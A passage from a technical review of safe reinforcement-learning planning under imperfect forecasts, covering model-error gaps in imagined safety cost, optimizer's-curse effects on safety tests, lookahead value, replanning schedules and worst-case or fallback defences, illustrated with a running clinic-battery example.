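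The usual warning signs did not reveal the error. One filter treats a state as unsafe when several models disagree about what will happen next, but here disagreement stayed low because the models made similar wrong predictions. Another filter compares the safety estimate with an updated version of itself. Both versions came from the same wrong model, so the comparison showed no problem for several steps after the car entered the zone.

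The car in this experiment became unsafe because the transitions had changed, not because a reward forecast was wrong. A more accurate reward preview would not have prevented the collision.

### Choosing among plans that look safe

A safety forecast that is right on average can still be wrong about the plans the planner chooses. The optimizer's curse makes the chosen plan's reward look too high, and a safety test can similarly make its harm look too low, because a dangerous plan passes the test only if the planner underestimates its harm.

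Suppose a planner considers several plans that each have a real safety cost of 0.03, above the limit of 0.02. The forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.006. The chance that at least one dangerous plan passes the test rises quickly with the number of plans:

| Dangerous plans considered | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
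| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 100 | 99% |

The dangerous plans that pass have an average forecast cost of about 0.0175, although each has a true cost of 0.03. If dangerous plans also tend to earn more, as they do when an operator sells the last unit of a reserve, the planner will prefer them to safe plans. With a hundred such plans to consider, it will almost always break the limit, even though its forecasts are unbiased overall.

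Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a learned simulator's confidence can match its errors on average but not for the plans the planner selects. The studies they reviewed do not show that models are well calibrated for rare hazards, where an underestimate would matter most.

Shared errors weaken this effect, as they do for rewards. The clinic's three possible sales all depend on the same power-cut forecast, so they pass or fail the test together, and one wrong forecast makes all three look safe.

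### How far does imagined safety cost differ from real cost?

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) provide the most direct measurement in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. Their CA-MAMBA system trains a team of agents in a learned simulator that predicts both reward and safety cost. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, where the cost is mainly the number of units lost, and on simulated robots, where the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit.

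#### Two sources of the gap

Shmueli and Shperberg derived an exact formula for the difference between a policy's real cost $J_C$ and its imagined cost $\hat J_C$ over $H$ steps:

$$J_C-\hat J_C=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

$B_c(t)$ is the error in the predicted cost of the current step. $B_V(t)$ is the error from predicting the wrong next state, measured by how much it changes the model's estimate of the remaining cost. Both are averages over the states the real system visits, and errors in opposite directions cancel. The proof adapts the simulation lemma by following the real path and adding up the model's error at each step.

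For the clinic, $B_c$ is zero if the state records whether the mains supply is on, because the planner uses the correct cost for a power cut with an empty battery. The whole gap then comes from $B_V$. After the sale, the real expected cost is 0.10 and the model's is 0.01, so the gap is 0.09.

#### Why they could not compute a safety margin

In principle, the formula gives a margin for error. If the average cost error is at most $\epsilon_c$ and the average transition error at most $\epsilon_P$, in total variation distance, the gap over 14 steps with $\gamma=0.99$ is at most

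$$13.1\,\epsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the range of the cost in one step. A policy whose imagined cost is below the limit by at least this amount would be safe in reality.

The cost error on the robot tasks was small, averaging at most 0.004 per step, which adds only about 0.05 to the margin. But the training records gave no useful limit on the transition error. They contained a different measure, the divergence between the model's prediction of the next hidden state and its estimate after receiving the next observation. Converting this into total variation distance gave an upper limit above 1, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1. Also, the divergence is positive even for a perfect model whenever the observation contains new information.

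The margin is useful only with much greater precision than that. If $\epsilon_P$ is above 0.16, the margin is larger than the biggest gap any model could produce. The researchers also estimated the distance more directly, at roughly 0.45 to 0.77 per agent. Because those are upper estimates, we can't conclude from them that the model was bad, but we also can't use them to show that any policy is safe.

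Teams of agents add another difficulty because the model predicts each agent's next state separately. Suppose two clinics on the same grid each have a 10 percent chance of a power cut and always lose power together. A model that predicts each clinic correctly but treats them as independent puts the chance of a joint cut at 1 percent instead of 10. The total variation distance between its joint forecast and the true distribution is 0.18. If patients can move to the other clinic when only one loses power, the main danger is a joint cut, and the model underestimates its probability by a factor of ten.

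#### What the comparison found

Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined and realised cost over 14-step windows in 18 training runs. The model underpredicted the cost in 17 of them, and the exception was a run with almost no realised cost.

In the two settings that used CA-MAMBA's standard rule for assigning costs to harm, the model underestimated the cost by about a third. In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines, the average imagined cost was 0.73 and the realised cost was 1.08, a shortfall of 33 percent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the imagined cost was 0.037 and the realised cost was 0.056, a shortfall of 35 percent, but the shortfall ranged from 4 to 68 percent across the three runs. In four other groups of HalfCheetah runs, which used different cost rules, the average shortfalls were two thirds or more, although some of the costs were close to zero.

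In the StarCraft battle, the error in the current step's cost explained less than 1 percent of the realised cost. The model underestimated future cost in all three runs, which suggests that it predicted the immediate cost of a casualty well but was too optimistic about how the battle would develop. On HalfCheetah, the two measured errors were too small to explain the gap, so its source is unclear.

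These figures are rough because the researchers ran each setting only three times and spread each episode's realised cost evenly over its length, which understates the cost of windows in which several units die at once. But the figures consistently point in the dangerous direction.

#### Setting the price of harm from imagined or measured cost

The size of the gap matters because many systems adjust the penalty for harm as they learn, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. SafeDreamer, an earlier single-agent system, uses the imagined cost for this when it trains in imagination. If the model always missed a third of the real cost, such a system would stop raising the penalty when the real cost was still about one and a half times the limit.

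CA-MAMBA still trains its policy on imagined costs, but it uses the cost of real episodes to set how heavily those imagined costs are penalized. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that if this process converges, the real expected cost is within the limit, whichever way the model is biased, but they do not prove that it will converge.

They compared both methods with several fixed weights on cost. "Parity" in the table is the weight at which cost and reward count equally in the policy update. Each figure is the average of three runs, and parity on HalfCheetah has two such sets of runs.

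| How the price of harm is set | StarCraft cost (limit 0) | HalfCheetah cost (limit 5) | HalfCheetah cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No price | 5.28 | 474 | 400 |
| From imagined cost | 2.49 | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| From measured cost | 2.05 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
| Fixed at parity | 1.75 | 0.6 and 2.4 | 2.7 and 1.2 |
| Fixed at five times parity | 8.00 | – | – |

In the StarCraft battle, the team lost about 2.49 units per episode with the imagined penalty and 2.05 with the measured one, and won 95 percent of battles with both. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.42), and three runs each are too few to establish it. On HalfCheetah, the averages were also better with the measured penalty. At the limit of 5, however, two of the three runs with the imagined penalty ended within the limit, compared with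 one of the three with the measured penalty.

The fixed penalty weights give clearer results. Weighting harm equally with reward cut the StarCraft cost by two thirds compared with no penalty, and the team won more battles, so the model's cost predictions were useful despite their bias. A weight five times higher made the agents avoid fighting. They won no battles and incurred the full cost of 8, because the benchmark also counts surviving units toward the cost when time runs out with enemies still alive.

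No penalty weight can help if the model predicts no harm. Shmueli and Shperberg give a simple example with two actions. The safe action has no reward and no cost, and the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the model predicts zero cost for both, the agent always picks the unsafe action. The measured cost stays above the limit, so the penalty weight rises forever, but the agent multiplies that weight by a predicted cost of zero.

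#### Other evidence

Few studies seem to compare imagined safety cost with real safety cost. Cao and Bansal counted failures but did not measure the gap in cost. In a survey citing 163 works, Wang and colleagues treat underestimated cost as a separate type of failure and warn that a collision alone does not show which part of the system went wrong first.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives indirect evidence that prediction errors can make an agent less safe. Its agent was less safe when trained on the total predicted cost of each imagined trajectory than when trained on the predicted cost of one randomly chosen step. The paper attributes this partly to prediction errors that build up along the trajectory and partly to a numerical problem in training, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

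### Safety limits that change over time

CA-MAMBA's tests used a fixed limit and an environment whose rules did not change. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) analyses the harder case where rewards, safety requirements and transitions all change between episodes. The agent has no preview and observes the reward and safety outcome only for the actions it takes, though it knows each episode's limit.

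The agent also has to know a *variation budget*, an upper limit on how much the environment will change in total. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm divides the episodes into blocks and restarts its estimates in each one so that old data don't distort them. Their proofs require either that the agent knows how much the safety requirements and transitions can change within each block, or that every episode has some policy that satisfies the safety requirements with at least a known amount to spare.

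For a problem with finite sets of states and actions and an amount $\xi$ to spare, their bound on both the dynamic regret and the total safety violation over $M$ episodes is of order

$$\xi^{-1}|S|^{2/3}|A|^{1/3}H^{5/2}M^{2/3}(B_\Delta+B_*)^{1/3},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $B_\Delta$ is the total change in the rewards, safety requirements and transitions, $B_*$ is the total change in the best policy, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Halving the amount to spare doubles the bound.

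If the total change stays fixed, the average violation per episode shrinks slowly as the agent gains experience, with eight times as many episodes needed to halve its bound. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, the total change grows in proportion to $M$, and so does the bound on total violation. The theorem then no longer shows that the agent becomes safer with experience.

Under the other condition, the designers can choose between a tighter regret bound and a tighter violation bound. At one end of the range, the regret bound grows as $M^{2/3}$ and the violation bound as $M^{5/6}$. At the other end, both grow as $M^{3/4}$. Ding and Lavaei observe that it is difficult or impossible to guarantee a small violation without knowing how the environment will change. A forecast of future safety requirements could provide some of this knowledge, but their analysis does not include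 one.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Ding and Lavaei bound a total in which a safe episode can offset a dangerous one. Suppose the clinic's limit is 0.02 a day, and its real safety cost is 0.10 a day for ten days and then zero for the next 40. The costs add up to 1, exactly what the limit allows over 50 days, so there is no violation by this measure, even though the clinic took five times the permitted risk on each of the first ten days.

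Ding and Lavaei justify the measure with supply chains and energy systems, where a policy may count as safe if supply and demand balance in the long run. That is reasonable when a later surplus can make up for an earlier shortage, but not in a clinic where one power cut could kill a patient, since extra power afterwards would not make up for the death.

Regret bounds can also leave out permanent harm. Zhang and colleagues' bound for MPDP assumes that the planner can recover from its mistakes. If an action leads to a state from which the planner can never return, the diameter $D$ in the bound is infinite, and the bound places no limit on the loss. A low bound for an environment where every mistake is recoverable therefore doesn't limit the loss in an otherwise similar environment that contains one such state.

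Replanning doesn't remove this risk, because a correct forecast may arrive too late. In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. A filter that could not adjust to ordinary errors in the world model intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

Learning the penalty for harm from real episodes has a related weakness, because the penalty rises only after the agents have exceeded the limit. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA's average cost reached 83 after 800,000 steps, then fell to 17 after a million. This is acceptable when a simulated robot briefly moves too fast, but a hospital could not accept power failures while its planner learned the right penalty. Shmueli and Shperberg accept that their method would also need a separate check on each action if even a single violation is intolerable.

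### Rare disasters that the planner rules out

A planner can also miss a disaster because its model treats the event as impossible. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that such disasters can occur even in a stable environment if people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

Under their definition, the event's real reward is far below what people expect, and its real probability is small but above zero, while people treat it as zero. If the clinic rounded a 1 percent chance of a power cut down to zero, the expected penalty for selling would also be zero, even if the penalty were raised from 1,000 to 1,000,000. A separate safety limit would not help either, because the forecast safety cost would also be zero.

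Misjudgement does not always change the best decision. In a one-step problem, a distortion that keeps all the rewards in the same order leaves the best action unchanged. Lee, Park and colleagues show that in a problem with two steps and three states, distorted probabilities can change the best policy even when people judge every reward correctly.

The paper also states that distortion never changes the best policy in a problem with only two states. That claim needs a further condition if rewards depend on the action. Suppose an agent can stay in state A for a reward of 1, or move to state B for no reward now and 3 at the next step. Over two steps, moving earns 3 and staying earns 2. If the agent perceives the reward of 3 as 1.5 and the other rewards correctly, staying looks better. A two-state battery is therefore not automatically immune to distortion.

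The argument is theoretical, and its account of human judgement is open to question. In Lee, Park and colleagues' own insurance example, most people pay 15 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. They give a rare danger too much weight, whereas the definition of a black swan requires them to ignore it. The definition may fit some automated forecasts better, such as those from a model trained on records in which the disaster never happened.

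Their main theorem separates estimation errors from perception errors. With enough data, an agent's estimates converge on the world as it perceives it. But under certain conditions, a gap remains between a policy's perceived value and its real value, and the guaranteed size of that gap grows with the size and probability of the misjudged losses. A clinic that logged short power cuts as equipment faults would have this problem, because its estimate of the chance of a cut would settle on the wrong number however many years of logs it kept.

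## How far ahead should the planner look, and how often should it replan?

A longer planning horizon gives the planner more information, but forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look. Frequent replanning keeps the forecast up to date, but it uses time, computing power and, for a robot, battery charge. The best horizon depends on how quickly the forecasts lose accuracy, and the best replanning schedule depends on how quickly the environment changes.

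### What is a correct preview worth?

Merlis and colleagues compare two agents that both know how likely each reward is. One of them also sees the actual rewards for the current step and the next $L-1$ steps. Their *competitive ratio* is

$$\mathrm{CR}^L=\inf_{\text{reward distributions}}\frac{V^0}{V^L},$$

where $V^0$ is the best expected return without the preview and $V^L$ is the best with it. The infimum picks out the distribution, among those with the same average rewards, for which the preview helps most. A ratio of one third means that the preview can triple the return.

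In the earlier example, where the clinic's price was 300 with probability one in ten, the ratio is 30 to 81, or 0.37. If the price is 3,000 with probability one in a hundred, the ratio is 30 to 89, or 0.34. As the price gets higher and rarer, the ratio approaches one third, because the clinic has three chances to see that price instead of one.

For a problem with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the table shows the most by which a preview can multiply the return.

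| Rewards the agent sees | Largest gain | Two actions, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | $HA$ | 20 |
| Three steps | $(H-2)A^3$ | 64 |
| Five steps | $(H-4)A^5$ | 192 |
| All steps | $A^H$ | 1,024 |

With $S$ states, the gain also cannot exceed $SAH$. Merlis and colleagues built environments that come within about a factor of two of the figures in the last column. In these environments, the agent waits at the root of a branching tree until it sees a reward at the end of some branch, then heads for it. An agent that sees only the current step cannot use its preview to choose a branch.

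Seeing far ahead helps much less when the agent has little choice about where to go next. If its actions have no effect on which state comes next, seeing beyond the current step adds nothing. In a problem like the clinic's, where the agent either takes a reward and stops or moves on, an agent that sees only the current reward can earn at least half as much as one that sees them all, but sometimes little more than that. Suppose the price is 30 now, and in the next hour it will be 3,000 with probability one in a hundred and zero otherwise. The clinic can expect 30 whether it sells or waits if it sees only the current price, and 59.70 if it sees both.

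These ratios are for the reward distributions where a preview helps most, and ordinary prices vary far less than those rewards do. Merlis and colleagues left approximate predictions to future work.

### Choosing after seeing the outcome

A preview helps because the planner can choose an action after seeing how it will turn out. For an agent that sees the current rewards, Merlis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information*, derives the recursion

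$$V_h(s)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\max_a\Big\{R_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')\Big\}\Big].$$

Here the average over rewards lies outside the maximum. An agent without a preview has to average first and then choose.

Suppose the price the clinic gets for a full battery is equally likely to be 10 or 50 in each of three hours. If it can't see prices before selling, it can expect 30 in any hour. Now suppose it sees each hour's price before deciding whether to sell. Before that price is revealed, a full battery is worth 30 in hour three. In hour two, the clinic sells if the price is 50 and otherwise waits, so the battery is worth the average of 50 and 30, which is 40. In hour one, it is worth the average of 50 and 40, which is 45. The battery would also be worth 45 if the clinic saw all three prices at the start, because either way it gets 50 unless the price is 10 in all three hours.

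Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions*, call this advantage the *Bellman-Jensen gap*. The name refers to Jensen's inequality, which here takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\max_a f(a,\sigma)\big]\ge\max_a\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[f(a,\sigma)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the preview and $f$ is the return. A gap can open at every decision, and the gaps add up through the recursion. The maximal gap is the value of knowing the whole future, which is 15 for the clinic. There is no gap at a decision where the same action is best under every outcome. Lu and colleagues study previews of transitions, but they note that the same analysis applies to previews of rewards.

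They also bound how far a planner with imperfect $K$-step forecasts falls short of one that knows the whole future. The bound has the same three parts as the one in their 2026 paper:

$$\frac{C_1\gamma^K\sqrt{K\log|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{6/5}(1-\gamma^{2K})}\;+\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^K)}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^j\epsilon_j\;+\;\text{a loss for actions that the forecast omits}.$$

$C_1$ is a constant, and $\epsilon_j$ is the forecast error $j$ steps ahead. The $C_1$ term is the loss from seeing only $K$ steps ahead. With $\gamma=0.95$, that term roughly halves when the window grows from one step to four.

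The sum over $\epsilon_j$ is a weighted average of the forecast errors, multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. If forecasts are equally accurate at every distance, a longer window does not increase the sum. If the error grows in proportion to distance, the sum is about 2.4 times as large with a four-step window as with a one-step window. The bound alone does not determine the best window, because the theorem gives no value for $C_1$.

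### BOLA and the wind-storage test

Lu and colleagues turn this analysis into an algorithm, BOLA (Bayesian Offline Learning with Online Adaptation). Before acting, BOLA samples many possible forecasts and calculates the average value of each ordinary state, so it does not need a separate value for every forecast. When a real forecast arrives, it finds the best sequence of $K$ actions, using the stored values to account for what happens after those actions.

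The test used a simulated wind farm that pays a penalty when it delivers more or less power than promised. The farm can store surplus power in a 10 kWh battery and use it to cover shortfalls. The simulation used Californian wind and price data from 2020 in five-minute steps, with nine levels of charging and discharging, and forecasts of one to four steps.

Costs fell with each extra step of forecast, and the first step reduced them most. When the researchers added errors of up to 30 percent to the forecasts, the savings shrank roughly in proportion to the error, and longer horizons were more sensitive to errors. Every version still saved money compared with a policy that used no forecast. However, the longest forecast covered only 20 minutes, so the test shows little about planning a day ahead.

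A separate test on 20 randomly generated MDPs suggests that forecasts help most when the agent starts in a low-value state. Four-step forecasts raised the expected return by 5.43 percent from the state with the lowest value and by 2.75 percent from the state with the highest.

BOLA commits to all $K$ actions before it receives another forecast. Pla and colleagues point out that this wastes information, because the agent chooses the later actions without the look-ahead it will have by then. Lu and colleagues expect replanning at every step to do better, but leave the analysis to future work.

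The best way to use each new forecast can also be hard to compute. Planning with two or more steps of transition look-ahead is NP-hard, so Pla and colleagues conclude that fast methods such as ordinary MPC must fall short of the best policy in some problems. A designer may therefore get better results from a short forecast that the planner can use optimally than from a long one that it can use only approximately.

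### Exact previews and safety

A preview can also help a controller stay within safety limits. Liu and Ozay (2023), in *Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control*, study controllers that have advance information about disturbances, such as bends in a road or gusts of wind. They work out the set of starting states from which a controller can keep the system safe forever. The *safety regret* of a $p$-step preview is the distance between that set and the larger set for an unlimited preview. They prove that, for linear systems that meet certain conditions, safety regret falls exponentially as $p$ grows.

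One of their examples is a system with a single state, whose deviation from a target grows unless the controller acts. With illustrative numbers, it is

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t+d_t,\qquad |u_t|\le 3,\quad |d_t|\le 1,$$

where $u_t$ is the control and $d_t$ the disturbance. The system is unsafe if $x$ goes beyond 10 in either direction. Without a preview, the controller can guarantee safety only from deviations of up to 2. Seeing the current disturbance extends the range to 3, and seeing one and two more steps extends it to 3.5 and 3.75. Even an unlimited preview cannot extend it beyond 4.

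This is a best-case measure, because it includes a state if a safe controller exists for at least one possible preview. At $x=3$ with a one-step preview, the system is safe only if the disturbance pushes it back towards the target with full force. If every disturbance pushes it away with full force, the safe range stays at 2, however long the preview is.

Liu and Ozay assume that the preview is exact. In the same example, suppose the controller allows a deviation of 3 because the preview shows $d=-1$, but the real disturbance is $+1$. Even the best control then leads to a deviation of $6-3+1=4$. The controller can at best hold it at 4, and only while every later disturbance is $-1$. Any other disturbance pushes the system beyond recovery.

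A controller can guard against losing its preview by ending each plan in a state that is safe without one. In the example, each plan would have to end with a deviation of at most 2. This makes the controller more cautious, so it can guarantee safety from fewer starting states, but Liu and Ozay prove that this loss shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. The guarantee still depends on the forecasts within the plan being correct.

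### When a longer horizon lowers the return

Suppose the clinic can sell now for 30. In each later hour, the price has a one-in-five chance of being 50 and is otherwise 10, independently of the other hours. Each hour's forecast is also either 50 or 10. The clinic trusts the forecasts and does not replan. If any hour within its horizon is forecast at 50, it waits for the first such hour. Otherwise, it sells now.

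Let $e$ be the probability that the forecast for a given hour is wrong. If no earlier hour shows 50, the clinic gains 20 by waiting for a correct 50 and loses 20 by waiting for a false one. Including that hour therefore changes the expected return by

$$20\times0.2(1-e)-20\times0.8e=4-20e.$$

The extra hour helps only if the forecast is wrong less than 20 percent of the time. False forecasts of 50 do so much damage because low prices are four times as common as high ones, so there are more chances for a low price to be wrongly forecast as high.

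The table shows the clinic's expected return when the error rate grows by a fixed number of percentage points per hour, up to 50 percent. Selling now always earns 30.

| Growth in error rate per hour | Horizon 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 34.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| 3 points | 33.4 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 37.6 |
| 6 points | 32.8 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| 12 points | 31.6 | 29.5 | 26.6 | 26.2 |

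With perfect forecasts, the clinic should look as far ahead as it can. As the forecast errors grow faster, the best horizon shrinks to six hours, then three, then one. In the bottom row, a clinic that looks three or more hours ahead earns less than one that ignores the forecast.

Looking further ahead does harm here only because the clinic treats every forecast as correct. If the clinic knew the error rates, it could ignore any forecast of 50 that is wrong more than 20 percent of the time, and the only downside of a longer horizon would be the extra computing. The regret bound for MPDP contains the same trade-off.

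### Training longer or acting on a fresher forecast

A planner that trains its policy inside a forecast also has to decide when to stop training. Lee and colleagues use the example of the robot that has to reach a moving box. In ten seconds, the robot could observe the box ten times and update its policy once after each observation, or observe it four times and update three times after each. The extra training brings the policy closer to the best one for the predicted position. But the robot has fewer observations to predict from, and it has to predict three seconds ahead instead of one.

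Lee and colleagues' regret bound for ProST separates the forecaster's error from the loss due to unfinished training. As training time increases, the upper bound on the forecaster's error rises or stays the same, while the upper bound on the loss due to unfinished training falls or stays the same. They choose the training time that minimises the sum of the two bounds.

The answer depends on how much more the environment changes when the gap between episodes is longer. If longer gaps bring no extra change, the agent should train for all the time it has. If change grows in proportion to the gap, the best number of updates is

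$$\Delta^*=1+\frac{\ln(k_{\text{agent}}/k_{\text{env}})}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of the training error that remains after each update, $k_{\text{env}}$ is proportional to the environment's rate of change, and $k_{\text{agent}}$ depends on the training method and the number of episodes. If each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, doubling the environment's rate of change shortens the best training time by six to seven updates. The formula minimises an upper bound on regret, so the training time it gives may not be the best in practice.

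Lee and colleagues tested five training times, from 38 to 190 small policy adjustments per episode. The reward again followed a sine wave, which moved further between episodes when training took longer. The second-longest training time, 152 adjustments, gave close to the best return. This supports a compromise between too little training and too much, but testing five training times on one regular wave cannot show how well the formula predicts the best time elsewhere.

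### Replanning on a limited budget

Musavi and Ornik analyse an agent that can observe its state and replan only at certain times. At each of these *update times*, it estimates the current transition probabilities, plans several steps ahead, and keeps the first step's policy until the next update. Between updates, it acts as though it were still in the last state it observed.

The regret at a skipped step consists of the regret carried over from the last update, a *time mismatch* and a *state mismatch*. The time mismatch arises because the transitions and rewards have changed since the plan was made, and the state mismatch because the agent has moved without observing where it is. The main part of the loss grows in proportion to the interval between updates and the rate of change, and is smaller when the effects of mistakes fade quickly.

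Suppose the mismatch starts at zero after each update and grows by $\epsilon$ per step. The average mismatch is $4.5\epsilon$ with an update every 10 steps and $9.5\epsilon$ with an update every 20 steps. Halving the number of updates roughly doubles the average mismatch.

An agent that keeps only the first step's policy can earn much less when rewards change. In the original example, the clinic's plan in hour one was to hold, hold again and then sell. An agent that repeated "hold" until its next update would never sell if no update came, so it would earn nothing. Even the original plan would have earned 10.

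*When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a robot with a fixed number of updates. Between updates, the robot predicts its most likely state instead of reusing the last one. The paper turns parts of the regret bound into a score for the expected loss from continuing without an update. The score combines the drift since the last update, the drift that could build up over the remaining steps, and a term for the time left. The robot updates when the score passes a threshold, or when waiting longer would leave too long a gap or an update unused.

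They compared this adaptive rule with eight other schedules in simulations of a Mars rover whose wheels slip by varying amounts. Every schedule had the same number of updates, and each regret figure is an average over 1,000 runs. They also tested the rule on a Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, in 15 indoor layouts at each of three obstacle densities. The drone was allowed six updates over 60 steps. The table shows some of the results.

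| Schedule | Rover regret, one late burst of change | Rover regret, three short bursts | Drone successes, dense obstacles | Drone collisions per layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.91 | 0.56 | 11 of 15 | 0.47 |
| Drift threshold | 3.87 | 0.68 | 10 of 15 | 0.60 |
| Evenly spaced | 4.93 | 0.61 | 8 of 15 | 0.87 |
| All near the start | 5.48 | 3.50 | 6 of 15 | 1.27 |

The adaptive rule had the lowest regret in all eight rover settings. Its advantage was largest when the robot could make only a few updates and the environment changed in a short burst. Across the eight settings, only 46 percent of its updates after the first fell in periods of rapid change, compared with 64 percent for the drift-threshold schedule. Updating whenever the environment changes quickly is therefore not the best rule, because the new information may not change the robot's next action.

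The drone results are weaker evidence for the adaptive rule. With dense obstacles, it succeeded in only one more layout than the drift-threshold schedule. With no obstacles, it succeeded in 14 of the 15 layouts, while evenly spaced updates with a tuned starting time succeeded in all of them.

The main rover simulations also gave the scheduler favourable conditions. It received the true transition probabilities at each update and exact limits on how fast they were changing. The researchers also chose which parts of the score to use in each setting. Musavi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheduler may do no better than evenly spaced updates if the limits on how fast the probabilities change are too loose. The robot knew its rewards throughout, so the experiments do not test when to refresh a reward forecast.

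### What replanning cannot repair

The regret bounds for both skip-update methods, much like MPDP's, assume that the effects of mistakes fade, so they do not cover a crash or any other permanent harm. The adaptive rule's score does not depend on whether the next action can be undone. An update also takes one step to complete, so the robot acts once more under its old policy after deciding to replan.

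A planner may do better to wait for the next forecast before taking an irreversible action. Suppose the clinic can sell for 20 in hour one or hour two, and a power cut with an empty battery carries a penalty of 1,000. The chance of a cut is 1 percent on current information. By hour two, an exact outage forecast will revise that chance to either zero, with probability 0.9, or 10 percent, with probability 0.1.

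Selling in hour one is worth $20-10=10$. If the clinic waits, it can sell for 20 when the risk is zero and keep its charge when the risk is 10 percent, so waiting is worth $0.9\times20=18$. Waiting would still be better if the hour-two price fell to 12.

Ordinary MPC would miss this advantage even if it replanned every hour. In hour one, it would use the 1 percent average for both hours and value a sale in either hour at 10, so its plan would show no benefit from waiting. If it sold at once and the outage forecast then rose to 10 percent, replanning could not restore the clinic's backup.

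## How can a planner be protected against a wrong preview?

Replanning protects a planner only when a better forecast arrives in time, and adjusting the penalty for harm based on measured harm works only after some harm has occurred. Designers can also build in protection before anything goes wrong. The planner can plan for the worst case, hand over to a safe policy when its uncertainty is high, follow the forecast only partly, or check every action first. None of these defences relies on the preview being right, and most of them lower the return when it is.

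### Planning for the worst case

A planner can lower its forecasts to the worst values it considers possible and choose the plan that looks best on those. To do this, it needs a limit on how bad things can get. Lecarpentier and Rachelson take the limit from the environment's rate of change. If no expected reward can change by more than $L_R$ per step, the lowest possible reward $\ell$ steps ahead is

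$$r_t(s,a)-L_R\,\ell.$$

For the transitions, the planner shifts as much probability towards the worst next state as a second limit allows. The algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), replans at every step, searching through possible sequences of actions as though it were playing against an opponent who picks the worst permitted environment. The search takes a lot of computation, because each extra step of depth multiplies the work by roughly the number of states times the number of actions.

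In a test of RATS, an agent starts between two goals, each worth 1, and loses 1 if it falls into a hole on the way. The right-hand goal is closer, so discounting makes it worth more. As time passes, one or both routes become slippery. A planner that expects current conditions to last always heads right, whereas RATS always heads left because the right-hand route would be risky if it became slippery.

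| Route that becomes slippery | RATS | Planner that expects no change | Planner that knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.026 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Both equally | −0.032 | −0.46 | −0.077 |
| Right | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.66 |

No planner can do better on average than one that knows the future, so the small leads over it in the table are probably sampling error. Caution lowered RATS's return by about 0.5 when the left route became slippery and raised it by about 1.45 when the right one did. The test does not measure how often each case would occur, so it does not establish whether caution increases the return on average.

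Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that their approach could extend to any uncertain model if the planner has bounds on how wrong it can be. The clinic could therefore subtract an allowance from its preview for each hour ahead:

| Allowance per hour | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Decision in hour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | hold |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | hold |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | sell |

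The real error two hours ahead was 40, so the allowance has to be at least 20 an hour to cover it. With that allowance, the clinic sells at once for 20 and its regret is 10, half of what it lost by trusting the preview. If hour three had really paid 50, the same allowance would have cost the clinic 30. An allowance of 10 an hour is too small to help, because the clinic still waits for hour three.

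A single allowance for every hour also wastes the hour-two forecast, which was exactly right. Suppose the clinic knew from experience that its forecast could be off by at most 5 for hour two and 40 for hour three. The worst-case prices for the three hours would be 20, 25 and 10, so the clinic would sell in hour two with no regret. Worst-case planning loses much less when the error limits reflect how accurate each forecast is.

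### Handing over to a safe policy

Designers often have a simple policy that they already trust, and a planner can use it whenever its own forecasts are too uncertain. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built a system called SOOPER on this idea. SOOPER learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain the model is about each state and action. It also has a budget $d$ for the safety cost of an episode. Before each action, it checks whether

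$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted safety cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. SOOPER raises this estimate by adding a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty to every predicted cost. If the check fails, the safe policy chooses the action.

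SOOPER treats rewards in the opposite way, adding a bonus where the model is uncertain. Training its policy in the learned model with this bonus leads the agent to seek out unfamiliar actions that still pass the safety check. The data from those actions make the model more certain, which lowers the penalty and lets the agent do more. An imagined episode ends wherever the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. This teaches the agent to avoid the handover when it can safely earn more by itself.

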